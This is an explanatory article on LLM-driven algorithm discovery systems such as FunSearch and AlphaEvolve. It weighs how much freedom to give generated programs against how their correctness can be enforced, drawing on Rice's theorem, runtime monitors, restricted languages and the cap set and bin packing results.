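# Expressiveness versus enforceability in LLM-driven algorithm and program discovery

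## How language models search for programs, and what can be restricted

LLM-driven program search finds algorithms and mathematical constructions by having a large language model (LLM) write computer programs. A fixed piece of code runs and scores each program, and the better ones go back to the model for its next attempt. The method grew out of genetic programming, which used hand-written rules instead of a model to mutate and recombine code. Google DeepMind made LLM-driven search widely known with FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product that any Google Cloud customer can run on their own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). Several open-source systems work the same way.

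Anyone who uses a language model to search for programs has to decide how much of the program the model may change and which properties every resulting program must have.

### The search loop

The search starts from a seed program, which has to run but may be very poor. Google's beginners' tutorial for AlphaEvolve uses a task that recurs throughout this literature, packing 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The tutorial's seed program puts one circle in the middle, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in a wider ring. The 26th sits near a corner because the program sets every position to zero at the start and never moves that one. A helper function then grows each circle until it touches a neighbour or a wall.

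The controlling software now picks a program from its archive, which at first holds only the seed. It pastes this "parent" into a prompt, together with a description of the task, some earlier programs that did well, and their scores. For longer code, the model usually replies with an edit, which gives a stretch of the existing text to find and new text to replace it. For short code, the designer can ask for a full rewrite instead. The evaluator, fixed code that the user supplies, runs the resulting candidate program, checks its output and gives it a score. The software adds the program and its score to the archive, then picks again. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give the whole cycle in six lines of pseudocode.

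AlphaEvolve's archive keeps a varied set of programs, because a search that always built on the single best one would soon produce only small variants of it. The archive combines two older methods: one divides the programs into separate populations, or "islands", and the other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each of several different kinds.

Many candidates fail, and *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, gives each kind of failure its own penalty. A reply with no edit scores −0.4, and an edit that changes nothing scores −0.3. A program that crashes, times out or otherwise produces no answer scores −0.2. A program that runs but returns a forbidden answer, such as overlapping circles, scores −0.1. Ordinary debugging deals with crashes, but forbidden answers are harder to deal with because they go unnoticed unless someone has written a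 check for them.

In most of these systems the model writes each candidate in one go, without running any code itself. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead uses an agent that runs its own experiments between the formal evaluations. A designer who uses such an agent has to consider what the code does while the model is still writing it, as well as afterwards.

### Where a designer can set limits

The most visible limit is on the text that the model may edit. In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the editable region with two comments, EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END. The search leaves the rest of the program, called the skeleton, unchanged. Python ignores these comments, so only the search software enforces the limit. Moving the markers can change the whole task. In an example from Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, placing them around an entire model-tuning routine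 lets the search try almost any kind of statistical model, while placing them around one step of data preparation lets it change only that step and keeps the model fixed. FunSearch had a narrow editable region, a single function inside a fixed skeleton.

A separate setting controls what the model can see. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the prompt contains only the editable region by default, but the user can add the surrounding fixed code.

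A second limit is the language. Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve work in Python, in the hardware language Verilog and in a compiler's intermediate code. A designer can instead offer a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language with only the operations chosen for one kind of task, so that a forbidden operation cannot be written. Restricting software libraries is stricter than allowing all of a general language but looser than using a DSL. Google Cloud suggests placing the import lines inside the editable region if any library will do, and outside it if the result must use a particular one. But Python accepts an import statement almost anywhere, so a fixed import line at the top of the file does not by itself keep other libraries out.

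A search can also restrict what a program does while it runs, including how long it takes, how much memory it uses, which files it opens and whether it reaches the network. FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), discarded every program that exceeded its time or memory limit. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a project in algebraic geometry, used a much stricter design. Its editable region is a pure function, which computes a result from its inputs and does nothing else, and the function's only input is a short fixed list of numbers describing the current state.

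The usual tool for limiting effects is a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a running process cannot reach the rest of the machine. AlphaEvolve's customers have good reason to use one, because the candidate programs run on their own computers and Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* leaves network, security and access controls to them. A sandbox can stop a bad program from deleting files or contacting a server, but it does not check whether the program's answer is correct, for example whether two circles overlap. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* treats isolation and correctness separately. The correctness tests run inside the isolated environment, but someone still has to write them.

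The last limit is on the outputs that the evaluator accepts. They must contain the right number and type of values and follow the rules of the problem. Even a check as routine as the type of value matters. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve users described candidates that raised their score by returning an unexpected type. The evaluator also has to be protected from the candidates. Wang and colleagues kept it in a separate, unchangeable file. Each program saved its answer to another file, which the evaluator then read.

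Designers also write rules into the prompt. The guidance text in *SpecEvo* (2026), for a related task with 21 circles in a rectangle, includes instructions to return exactly 21 rows and to keep the circles from overlapping. Such rules may well prevent many wasted candidates, but a program that breaks one is penalized only if the evaluator also checks it.

### Program space, solution space and admissibility

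The program space is the set of programs the search may generate. The solution space is the set of objects or answers the evaluator will accept for scoring. The two are easy to confuse because each run links a program to a solution, but a designer can change either space without changing the other.

In the circle-packing example, a program that lays out rings and one that runs a numerical optimiser are far apart in program space but might return the same packing. If the skeleton allowed only concentric rings, many valid packings would remain in the solution space, but no permitted program could produce them. The solution space can also change independently of the program space. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) rewrote the evaluator for one mathematical inequality to accept a larger class of functions, and all three search methods they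 tried then found a better bound.

Expressiveness is the range of behaviours that the permitted programs can produce. Enforceability is the degree to which a mechanical check or a fixed design can ensure that only admissible results, meaning those that satisfy every stated hard rule, are accepted. A high score does not necessarily mean that a program is admissible, and Google gives conflicting advice on how to score programs that break hard rules. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends treating correctness as a hard gate, so a wrong candidate gets a failure score however fast or resource-efficient it is. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends turning even hard constraints into graded penalties, so that the score shows the search how close a program is to meeting them. For example, a program that passes four out of five tests scores 0.8.

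Both pieces of advice make sense if they apply at different stages. A program that breaks one rule may be worth keeping in the archive, because it can be a useful parent for a program that breaks none, but it should not be shipped. With graded penalties alone, a large enough gain in performance can outweigh a small violation, so a designer who uses them also needs a separate pass-or-fail check on any program the search returns.

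### When the discovery is an object

Suppose that a run on the circle task has ended and produced a packing. The packing is a list of 78 numbers, three for each circle: the coordinates xᵢ and yᵢ of the centre, and the radius rᵢ. The evaluator first checks that every circle lies inside the square:

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ

It then checks that no two circles overlap, which means that for every pair the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the radii:

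√((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ

For 26 circles, this takes 104 comparisons with the walls and 325 between pairs of circles. A careful evaluator also checks that there are exactly 26 circles, no radius is negative and every value is a finite number. If every check passes, the score is the sum of the radii. Otherwise, the evaluator in Google's tutorial returns minus infinity and a note on what went wrong for the model to use next time.

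None of these conditions refers to the program, so the packing can be verified without it. The program may be badly written, may have found the packing by luck, or may contain only the 78 numbers. Novikov and colleagues relied on this for many of their mathematical problems. They evolved search programs that were given the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Such a program has to work only once. For discoveries of this kind, leaving the program space unrestricted does not weaken enforceability, as long as the candidate cannot tamper with the check.

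The check must still match the intended problem. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, while two open-source systems allow small errors, up to 10⁻⁷ in ShinkaEvolve and 10⁻⁶ in OpenEvolve. These rules define slightly different solution spaces, and the difference matters because the records differ only from the fourth decimal place on. Wang and colleagues searched under the loosest of the three rules, then shrank all 26 radii by 10⁻⁶ to remove any tolerated overlap. This lowered the total by 0.000026, and their packing still beat AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276.

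A more serious case is the third autocorrelation inequality. Each candidate is a step function, which may take negative values, and the evaluator uses it to compute an upper bound on a constant. The correct formula uses the largest absolute value of a derived sequence. AlphaEvolve's published code instead took the absolute value of the largest value, so it missed negative values of larger magnitude. Wang and colleagues report that under the correct formula, the function behind AlphaEvolve's bound of 1.4557 gives a substantially worse bound. People could find the evaluator's error and measure its effect because the function was available to recheck.

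### When the discovery is an algorithm

Other searches look for a rule that people will go on using. An object y is admissible if it satisfies the conditions, whereas a program p is admissible if its output p(x) satisfies them for every x in X, the set of inputs it may receive. The evaluator runs p on a finite sample of X, which in most practical problems is a tiny fraction of X.

Novikov and colleagues give an example from Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve evolved a short function that takes the processor time and memory that a job needs, and the amounts that a machine has free, and returns a priority for that machine. They scored candidates in a simulator built from historical snapshots of Google's workload, then tested the winner on recent data that the search had not used. In service, the function recovers on average 0.7% of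 Google's computing resources, which is good evidence of its performance.

The score does not prove that the function works for every job. The function, as printed, divides by the ratio of processor time needed to processor time free. A job that needed no processor time would make that ratio zero, and the function would fail. Testing on snapshots that contain no such job would not reveal this. Borg may never pass such a job to the function, but that assurance would come from Borg rather than from the score.

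A caching rule has the same problem. It decides which stored item to discard when a fast memory is full, and the designer might require that it never discards an item still in use. That requirement must hold for every sequence of requests, and with 1,000 possible items, there are 10³⁰⁰ different sequences of just 100 requests. Unlike the list of 78 numbers, the rule doesn't produce a single finished output that somebody could check once.

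More tests help, but they still show only that a program works on the inputs tested. When AlphaEvolve optimised low-level code for the attention operation in a language model, Novikov and colleagues compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. This was enough to guide the search, but they had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which takes far more work.

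Users can sometimes check each answer as it arrives. In the second task of Google's tutorial, the model evolves a rule for planning a short round trip through 50 cities, and the evaluator scores it on five fixed maps. It is unknown whether the rule works on every other map, but a user can easily check that a particular trip visits each city once, and use a simpler method if it does not. This takes some time on every use and requires a fallback method. It also works only for requirements that a single answer can violate. A requirement such as "no job waits for ever" applies to an endless series of decisions, so no single decision can violate it.

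Some algorithms can be verified for every input with a single finite check. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It has to work for infinitely many matrices, but it corresponds to a way of building a fixed 16 × 16 × 16 table of numbers. If all 4,096 entries come out exactly right, the algorithm is correct for all matrices. Usually no such check is available for a scheduling or caching rule written in ordinary Python.

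Borg instead gets its guarantee by filtering machines before the evolved function runs. It removes every machine that is unavailable or unable to run the job, and the function only ranks the rest. A bad ranking can waste capacity, but it cannot put a job on a machine that is too small, because the model was not allowed to write the code that checks whether a machine is large enough.

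## What theory says about restricting programs and guaranteeing their behaviour

Borg's guarantee comes from a filter that engineers wrote and that the search cannot change. If the model instead wrote the whole scheduler, filter included, in a general-purpose language such as Python, no automatic checker could read each candidate program and accept exactly those that never put a job on a machine too small for it. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

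### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial property of program behaviour, no checker can always finish and correctly determine whether each possible program has that property. A program's behaviour is the output it gives for each input, or its failure to give one. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

A checker that accepted exactly the programs that never return a packing with overlapping circles would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. For any program M and input w, we can write a program N that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and then returns a packing in which two circles overlap. If M stops on w, N returns the bad packing, so the checker has to reject N. If M runs forever on w, N never returns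 anything, so the checker has to accept it. The checker's answer about N would therefore reveal whether M stops on w.

Other rules require a program to return an answer, such as a valid packing. A program that runs forever breaks such a rule, so the proof now has N end by returning a valid packing. The checker would then accept N exactly when M stops.

Many checks are still possible. A tool can decide questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an import statement. It can also run the program on one input within a time limit to see what it does, which is how an evaluator checks a packing. People can prove that a particular program is correct, as the experts did for AlphaEvolve's attention code. The theorem does not rule out checking the matrix algorithm with 48 multiplications, because that algorithm is a fixed list of sums and products without loops, so a finite check is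 enough.

Every automatic checker for a rule about a program's behaviour on all inputs, in a language like Python, either makes mistakes or sometimes fails to answer. An evaluator that tests a sample of inputs will accept some programs that fail on other inputs. A checker that always answers and never accepts a bad program must reject infinitely many good ones. If it rejected only finitely many, a designer could list them as exceptions and get a perfect checker, which is impossible.

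Suppose a program contains a line that would return an overlapping packing, but only under a condition that never holds. A conservative checker that cannot prove the condition never holds will reject the program, although it is harmless. Compilers for strictly typed languages such as Java reject harmless programs for similar reasons. The loss is often slight, because the programmer or the model can delete the line and get an acceptable program with the same behaviour. A checker can also require a proof with each program, which is one form of the contracts that a later section covers.

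A designer can avoid rejecting good programs in advance by letting programs run and stopping any that is about to break a rule. Another option is to use a language that cannot express forbidden programs.

### Watching the program while it runs

A monitor has to check only the current run of a program, not every possible run. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only follow the program's steps and halt it just before a forbidden one. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms work this way.

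Schneider treats a run as a sequence of steps, possibly endless, and derives three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet:

- The rule must judge each run by itself, because the monitor has no information about other runs. This excludes a general ban on leaking secrets. Whether an output gives a secret away depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.
- If the beginning of a run breaks the rule, no continuation can make it good again. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot wait for a later step to put things right.
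- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all of these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens.

One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows every step until the first read, and afterwards it halts the program at the first attempt to send.

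A monitor of this kind cannot enforce the rule that a customer who has paid must receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the program may still deliver, so the monitor can never establish a violation. It can enforce a weaker rule, that after a payment the seller's program does nothing except deliver the service, but a program can obey that rule by doing nothing.

Requirements for evolved algorithms divide in the same way. The requirement that a caching rule never discard an item still in use is a safety property, and a monitor can check it by comparing each proposed discard with the list of items in use. A requirement that no job wait forever is not a safety property, for the same reason as in the payment example.

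Replacing a ban on waiting for ever with a deadline helps only in some cases. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no halting monitor can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit.

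The time limits in a search have a similar weakness. A monitor can stop any candidate that reaches 1,000 seconds, but it cannot ensure that the candidate has produced an answer by then. This does little harm during the search, since a candidate without an answer gets a failing score. In a data centre, halting the scheduler leaves jobs waiting, so the operator needs a fallback. For the caching rule, the monitor could instead discard an item that is not in use and let the program continue. Schneider also discusses replacing forbidden steps in this way, and notes that some safety properties do not allow it.

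In practice, monitoring also requires that the program cannot alter the monitor and that the monitor covers every way of performing the forbidden action. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden. A Python program, for instance, can reach the network through dozens of libraries or by starting another program. Full coverage is much easier if the candidate can act only through the value it returns, as with the pure functions in the algebraic geometry project described earlier.

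When a designer cannot express a rule in a form that a monitor can check, they can substitute a stricter rule that it can check, since any run that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the original. The monitor will then also halt some harmless runs. Schneider points out the extreme case, a rule so strict that it permits no runs.

### The price of a language in which every program halts

A restricted language needs no checker or monitor for the property it guarantees. For example, every program halts in a language that has whole numbers, arithmetic, and loops whose number of repetitions is set before they begin, but no open-ended "while" loops and no functions that call themselves.

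But some functions are now out of reach, and a short argument shows that this is true of any such language. Let L be a language in which every program halts, and suppose that a computer can list its programs one after another as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and can run any of them. Each program takes a whole number and returns a whole number. Define a new function d by

d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1

To compute d(5), a computer finds p₅ in the list, runs it on the input 5 until it halts, as every program in L does, and adds 1 to the result. So a program that always halts can compute d, but no program in L does. If pₖ did, d(k) would equal pₖ(k), but d(k) is defined as pₖ(k) + 1. This is called a diagonal argument because it changes the entries on the diagonal of a table whose rows are programs and whose columns are inputs.

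Adding d to L as a built-in operation does not help, because the enlarged language still cannot express some other function that always halts. Python avoids the contradiction only because some of its programs never stop. If pₙ runs forever on the input n, then d(n) has no value, so d no longer always halts.

Computing d mostly consists of running other programs written in L, so by the same argument, nobody can write an interpreter for L in L. The blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) mentions this limitation.

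In practice, people seldom want these missing functions. A search that discards every candidate after a time limit already excludes programs that run longer. The language with preset loops can also simulate any Python program for a number of steps computed in advance, which is enough for practically every algorithm in ordinary use. The more serious drawback is that programs can become longer.

Manuel Blum proved in *On the Size of Machines* (1967) that some functions L can compute need much longer programs in L than in a general-purpose language. For any computable growth rate f, however steep, there is such a function whose shortest general-purpose program has some length n and whose shortest program in L is longer than f(n). If f(n) is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, that bound already has 309 digits when n is 10.

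The proof reuses the diagonal argument. For any number m, only finitely many programs in L have at most 2 to the power 2ᵐ symbols, so a computer can number them and build a finite table in which entry k is one more than the output of program k on input k. The function f looks up its input in this table and returns 0 for any input beyond the end. L can compute f, provided that it can store a finite table, but none of the numbered programs does so. A general-purpose program for f can build the table instead of storing it, so it needs only an interpreter for L, the instructions for building the table, and the digits of m. Its length grows only with the number of digits in m, so for a large enough m it is shorter than m symbols.

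*Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* attributes the difference in length to where termination is proved. The code of a program in a language like L has to guarantee that the program stops, while a programmer using a general-purpose language can prove this separately or not at all.

The post uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers as an example. The usual method subtracts the smaller number from the larger until one of them is zero, and can be written in four short equations. It always stops because the sum of the two numbers falls at every step. The post compares this with Gödel's T, a language whose only form of repetition counts down by one, where the program is awkward to write and slow to run.

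A less restrictive language does better. If it allows a loop with a preset limit and an early exit, the programmer can set the limit to the sum of the two numbers, which adds a few symbols to the program. But this works only if the programmer knows a limit. The Collatz procedure halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, until it reaches 1. It takes a few lines of Python, but the programmer doesn't know what limit to set because nobody has proved that the procedure stops for every positive whole number.

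Blum's theorem guarantees only that bad cases exist, as acknowledged in the post, so it does not predict how much longer a typical scheduling rule would become. A DSL with well-chosen operations may well make typical programs shorter, a possibility discussed in the later section on restricted languages.

Program length matters to a search because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can make a mistake at each one. If each token had a 99% chance of keeping the program correct, a 100-token program would succeed about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token program about once in 23,000 attempts. Real models are far more reliable than this on routine code, and a search can correct mistakes over several rounds. Even so, longer programs take more time to write and fill more of the prompt when the search reuses them as parents for new programs.

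### When a limit helps a search with a fixed budget

Restricting programs can also speed up a search by reducing wasted evaluations. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) describes each new program as a random draw from a distribution q that depends on the prompt and the parent programs. The chance that the next program belongs to a set A is then q(A). Let D be the set of admissible programs that beat the best score so far, and let R be the set of programs that the designer permits.

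Without a limit, each evaluated candidate succeeds with chance q(D). If only programs in R reach the evaluator, the chance becomes

q(D and R) / q(R)

The limit helps when this is larger than q(D). Multiplying both sides by q(R) and dividing by q(D) gives the condition

q(D and R) / q(D) > q(R)

The left side is the share of improvements that lie in R, weighting each program by how often the model would write it. The right side is the share of all proposals that lie in R. Restriction therefore helps exactly when R holds a larger share of the improvements than of the proposals.

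Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in 10,000 is an admissible improvement, so q(D) = 0.0001, and that one proposal in ten lies in R, so q(R) = 0.1. If half of the improvements lie in R, the chance per evaluation is 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005, which is five times q(D). If only 5% of the improvements lie in R, the chance is 0.000005 / 0.1 = 0.00005, which is half of q(D). The table applies these chances to a budget of 2,000 evaluations.

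| Search | Chance per evaluation | Average evaluations per success | Chance of at least one success in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 18% |
| Limit that keeps half of the improvements | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 63% |
| Limit that keeps 5% of the improvements | 0.00005 | 20,000 | 10% |

With these numbers, the limit leaves the chance unchanged if it keeps 10% of the improvements, and raises it tenfold, the maximum possible, if it keeps all of them.

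A perfect filter for the hard rules would keep every program in D, because they all obey those rules, so it could never lower the success rate. By Rice's theorem, no such filter exists for most rules about how a program behaves on all inputs. A designer who wants R to contain only admissible programs will therefore usually have to leave out some admissible ones too. Whether the search gains or loses depends on how many of those were improvements.

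How the designer imposes the limit also matters. If the model writes freely and a filter discards programs outside R, the filter saves evaluations but not model calls. In the example, 2,000 evaluations would require about 20,000 programs from the model. The chance that a model call leads to a success is q(D and R), which cannot exceed q(D), the chance without the filter. In the favourable case it is half of q(D).

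Filtering therefore lowers the average cost of a success only if evaluations are expensive enough relative to model calls. Let a model call cost c and an evaluation cost e, and ignore the cost of the filter. The average cost of a success is (c + e) / q(D) without the filter and (c + q(R)e) / q(D and R) with it. When R keeps half of the improvements, the filter lowers this cost if a model call costs less than 80% of an evaluation. A search that runs each candidate for 1,000 seconds may easily meet that condition, but one that checks each candidate in a millisecond probably will not.

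A designer can avoid the wasted calls by getting the model to write only programs in R, through the prompt, a narrower editable region, or constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden tokens as the model writes. But these methods also change which permitted programs the model tends to write. The success rate may therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives, and only an experiment can show which.

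The formula also assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. In a real search, the model may use one candidate as the parent of later ones. A program outside R might lead to an improvement without being one itself, so discarding it can do harm that the formula does not count.

The formula also leaves out how good the best remaining program is. Suppose the circle-packing skeleton allows only concentric rings. Many ring layouts might beat the seed program, so the search would improve quickly at first. Once it had found the best ring layout, the chance of further improvement would be zero, however large the budget. D shrinks every time the best score rises, and the programs left in it may be quite different from those that made the early gains, so a restriction that helps early in a run can hurt later.

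### How the model's own habits narrow the space

Even without an explicit limit, a search covers only a small part of the program space. Leleu and colleagues use X for the space of all code and W for the smaller set of programs that match the model's learned picture of plausible algorithms. The model implicitly restricts the search to W. The boundary of W is not sharp, because a model that samples its tokens can occasionally produce a very odd program, so W is best understood as the programs the model has a realistic chance of writing within the search budget.

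A limit that excludes only programs outside W changes almost nothing, since q(R) is already close to 1. If a designer instead chooses a language that is rare in the model's training data, q(R) may be tiny, and a filter would discard nearly everything the model writes. Being in W doesn't guarantee that a program is admissible, because an inadmissible program can look just as plausible as an admissible one.

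The prompt and the choice of parents both shift these habits. Leleu and colleagues report that a prompt with too little information about the task can make a search stall among overly general ideas. Their method changes how parents are chosen. The model labels each program with the concepts it uses and arranges those concepts in a tree, from general to specific. The software then divides the archive into high-scoring and low-scoring programs and estimates how common each concept is in the two groups. Programs whose concepts are more typical of the high-scoring group become parents more often.

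Leleu and colleagues tested their method on several mathematical problems, including circle packing, with 60 runs of 25 rounds each. On average it scored better than choosing every parent at random. It also did better than two rival strategies, one favouring the best program and the other drawing from the best five. All three strategies followed their own rule with a probability of 85% and otherwise picked a random parent. In the more successful runs, the method had identified much the same useful concepts as in the less successful ones, but had learned far more about which concepts to avoid.

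This fits the condition for a helpful limit, since a search can drop a concept with little loss if it appears often in proposals but seldom in good programs. It is weaker evidence than a direct test, because Leleu and colleagues sorted the runs by final score and then looked for differences. Their method also worked mainly by making poor runs rarer, and they leave improving the best results to future work.

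## The case for evolving one function inside a fixed skeleton

One of the simplest ways to restrict a search is to have the model write a single function and keep everything else, including the code that enforces the rules, in a fixed skeleton. FunSearch worked this way, and the approach is still common in the search for heuristics, which are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (Nguyen, Bui et al., 2026) describes evolved heuristics as typically components of a larger solver, such as the rule that scores its next move.

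### Why FunSearch fixed the rest of the program

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they fix the skeleton to improve performance. When a model has to write a whole program, much of its output is code that people already know how to write, and a mistake in that code can ruin a program whose central idea is good. With those parts fixed, the model works only on the decision that is hardest to get right. They concede that a skeleton may exclude some programs. Someone also has to be able to write the skeleton, and they say that FunSearch works best on problems with an isolated part to evolve, a fast evaluator, and graded scores instead of pass or fail.

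Fixing the skeleton gives up surprisingly little in the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2 and no three different lists in the collection add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n, and mathematicians know the answer only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, so nobody can try every collection of them.

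The skeleton is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never reverses a choice. It calls the evolved function to get a priority for each list, then goes through the lists from highest to lowest priority, adding each one unless that would complete a forbidden triple. The result is a cap set whatever the priorities are.

This skeleton can also produce every largest cap set. Let S be one of them, and suppose the function returns 1 for the lists in S and 0 for all others. The algorithm processes the lists in S first and adds them all, because they contain no forbidden triple. The restriction therefore narrows the program space without excluding any of the objects the search is for. But it affects which objects have short programs, and so which ones the model is likely to find.

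Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried a looser version in which the function could depend on the lists already in the set. To their surprise, this did not improve on the simple version.

### Results in mathematics

For n from 3 to 7, FunSearch matched the largest cap sets known at the time. For n = 8, it found one with 512 lists, breaking the previous record of 496. Anyone can check this set quickly with a computer. For each of its 130,816 pairs of lists, exactly one other list would complete a forbidden triple, so the computer only has to confirm that this list is not in the set.

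Only four of 140 runs found the set of 512. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as evidence of a "reproducibility crisis" in the field. The figure is accurate, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported it for this one task, which they described as particularly challenging. At that success rate, another team would need about 104 runs for a 95% chance of finding such a set, but the difficulty of repeating the discovery does not cast doubt on the set itself.

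FunSearch was much more reliable on a related problem, which concerns how fast cap sets grow. For large n, the largest cap set has roughly Cⁿ members, where C is a constant called the capacity. Mathematicians had proved that C is at most 2.756 and at least 2.2180. They raise the lower bound by finding better "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. (The name has nothing to do with admissible programs.)

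Using a similar greedy skeleton, FunSearch found a full-size admissible set of 12-digit lists, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the evolved function and noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the digits within any group left the whole set unchanged, so they rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry. The new search found sets for 15 and 24 digits, which raised the bound to 2.2194 and then 2.2202. The researchers call this the largest improvement in 20 years, though the lower bound is still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

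The table gives the success rates that Romera-Paredes and colleagues report for these tasks and for bin packing, which the next part explains.

| Task | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set, n = 8 | 140 | 4 found the set of 512 |
| Admissible set, 12 digits | 5 | All beat the old bound, and 3 found a full-size set |
| Symmetric admissible set, 15 digits | 5 | All beat the old bound, and 2 found a full-size set |
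| Symmetric admissible set, 24 digits | 5 | All beat the old bound |
| Online bin packing | 10 | All beat both standard rules |

The symmetry result is good evidence that a tighter restriction can help. Less than 1% of the full-size sets for 12 digits have this symmetry, so the new skeleton excluded nearly all of them. But all three unrestricted runs that found a full-size set had found a symmetric one. The condition in the previous section weights each improvement by how often the model would write a program for it, and by that measure symmetric sets were common. For 15 digits, FunSearch found a full-size set only with the restriction.

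Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tested whether the skeleton helped on the 15-digit task. They tried a looser version in which the evolved function had to produce the entire ordered list of candidates instead of scoring them one at a time. None of the looser version's five runs found a full-size set, compared with two of five for the standard version, and its sets were smaller on average.

The difference in full-size sets could easily be luck. If both versions were equally good, the standard version would get both of the two successes in ten runs 2 times in 9. The difference in average size is stronger evidence. But the looser version still used the greedy algorithm to reject forbidden combinations, so the experiment did not test a search over whole programs. The experiment also used a 2023 model, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes in the routine code that the skeleton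 supplies.

In another experiment, random edits replaced the language model. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 lists short of the full 3,003. This was still better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues had expected, and they attribute this partly to the skeleton.

### Packing bins with a function that cannot overfill them

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

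Romera-Paredes and colleagues print the skeleton that they used. It does the following for each item:

1. Fixed code lists the bins that have room for the item, including empty ones.
2. It passes the item's size and the free space in each listed bin to the evolved function, which returns a score for each bin.
3. Fixed code puts the item into the bin with the highest score, or the first of these if there is a tie, and updates that bin's free space.

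The search starts from best fit, written as a function that returns minus the space left over. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also publish the function that did best on a standard benchmark, where each bin holds 150 units and the items range from 20 to 100. Its score depends only on the gap, the free space that would remain in the bin after adding the item:

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
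| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | between 0.9 and 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

An item therefore goes into a bin that it would almost fill, if there is one. Otherwise it goes into the first bin that would still have more than 21 units free. Suppose that items of 90, 45, 60 and 100 arrive in that order:

| Item | Best fit | Evolved function |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Bin 1, leaving 60 | Bin 1, leaving 60 |
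| 45 | Bin 1, leaving 15 | Bin 2, leaving 105 |
| 60 | Bin 2, leaving 90 | Bin 1, leaving 0 |
| 100 | Bin 3, leaving 50 | Bin 2, leaving 5 |
| Bins used | 3 | 2 |

The two rules first choose different bins at the second item. Best fit scores bin 1 at −15 and an empty bin at −105, so it uses bin 1. The evolved function scores bin 1 at 0.97 and an empty bin at 0.99, so it opens bin 2. This helps because the next item fills bin 1 exactly. If the second item had been the last, best fit would have used one bin and the evolved function two.

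A function that always chose the emptiest bin would use four bins for the same items. That packing would be wasteful but valid, since no bin would be overfull. The skeleton prevents overfilling for every list of items because it chooses only from bins with room. If the function returns too many scores, the highest may not correspond to any listed bin, in which case the program crashes instead of overfilling a bin. The function also receives a copy of the free-space figures, so it cannot change the real ones by overwriting its input.

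The proof of this uses only the fixed lines, so nobody has to read the evolved function. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the theorem concerns checkers for arbitrary programs. The proof does assume that the function affects the rest of the program only through the scores it returns. A Python function running in the same process could, in principle, break this assumption by replacing the code that lists the bins with room. FunSearch ran its candidates in a sandbox, and the skeleton checked each finished packing before scoring it. Someone using an evolved function in a live system would need to isolate it too.

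The skeleton prevents the function from moving an item after placing it, holding an item back, or looking at later items before deciding. The standard online problem forbids all three, so there the skeleton only enforces the rules of the task. But if a warehouse could set aside five parcels while waiting for better matches, someone would have to rewrite the skeleton before an evolved function could use that option.

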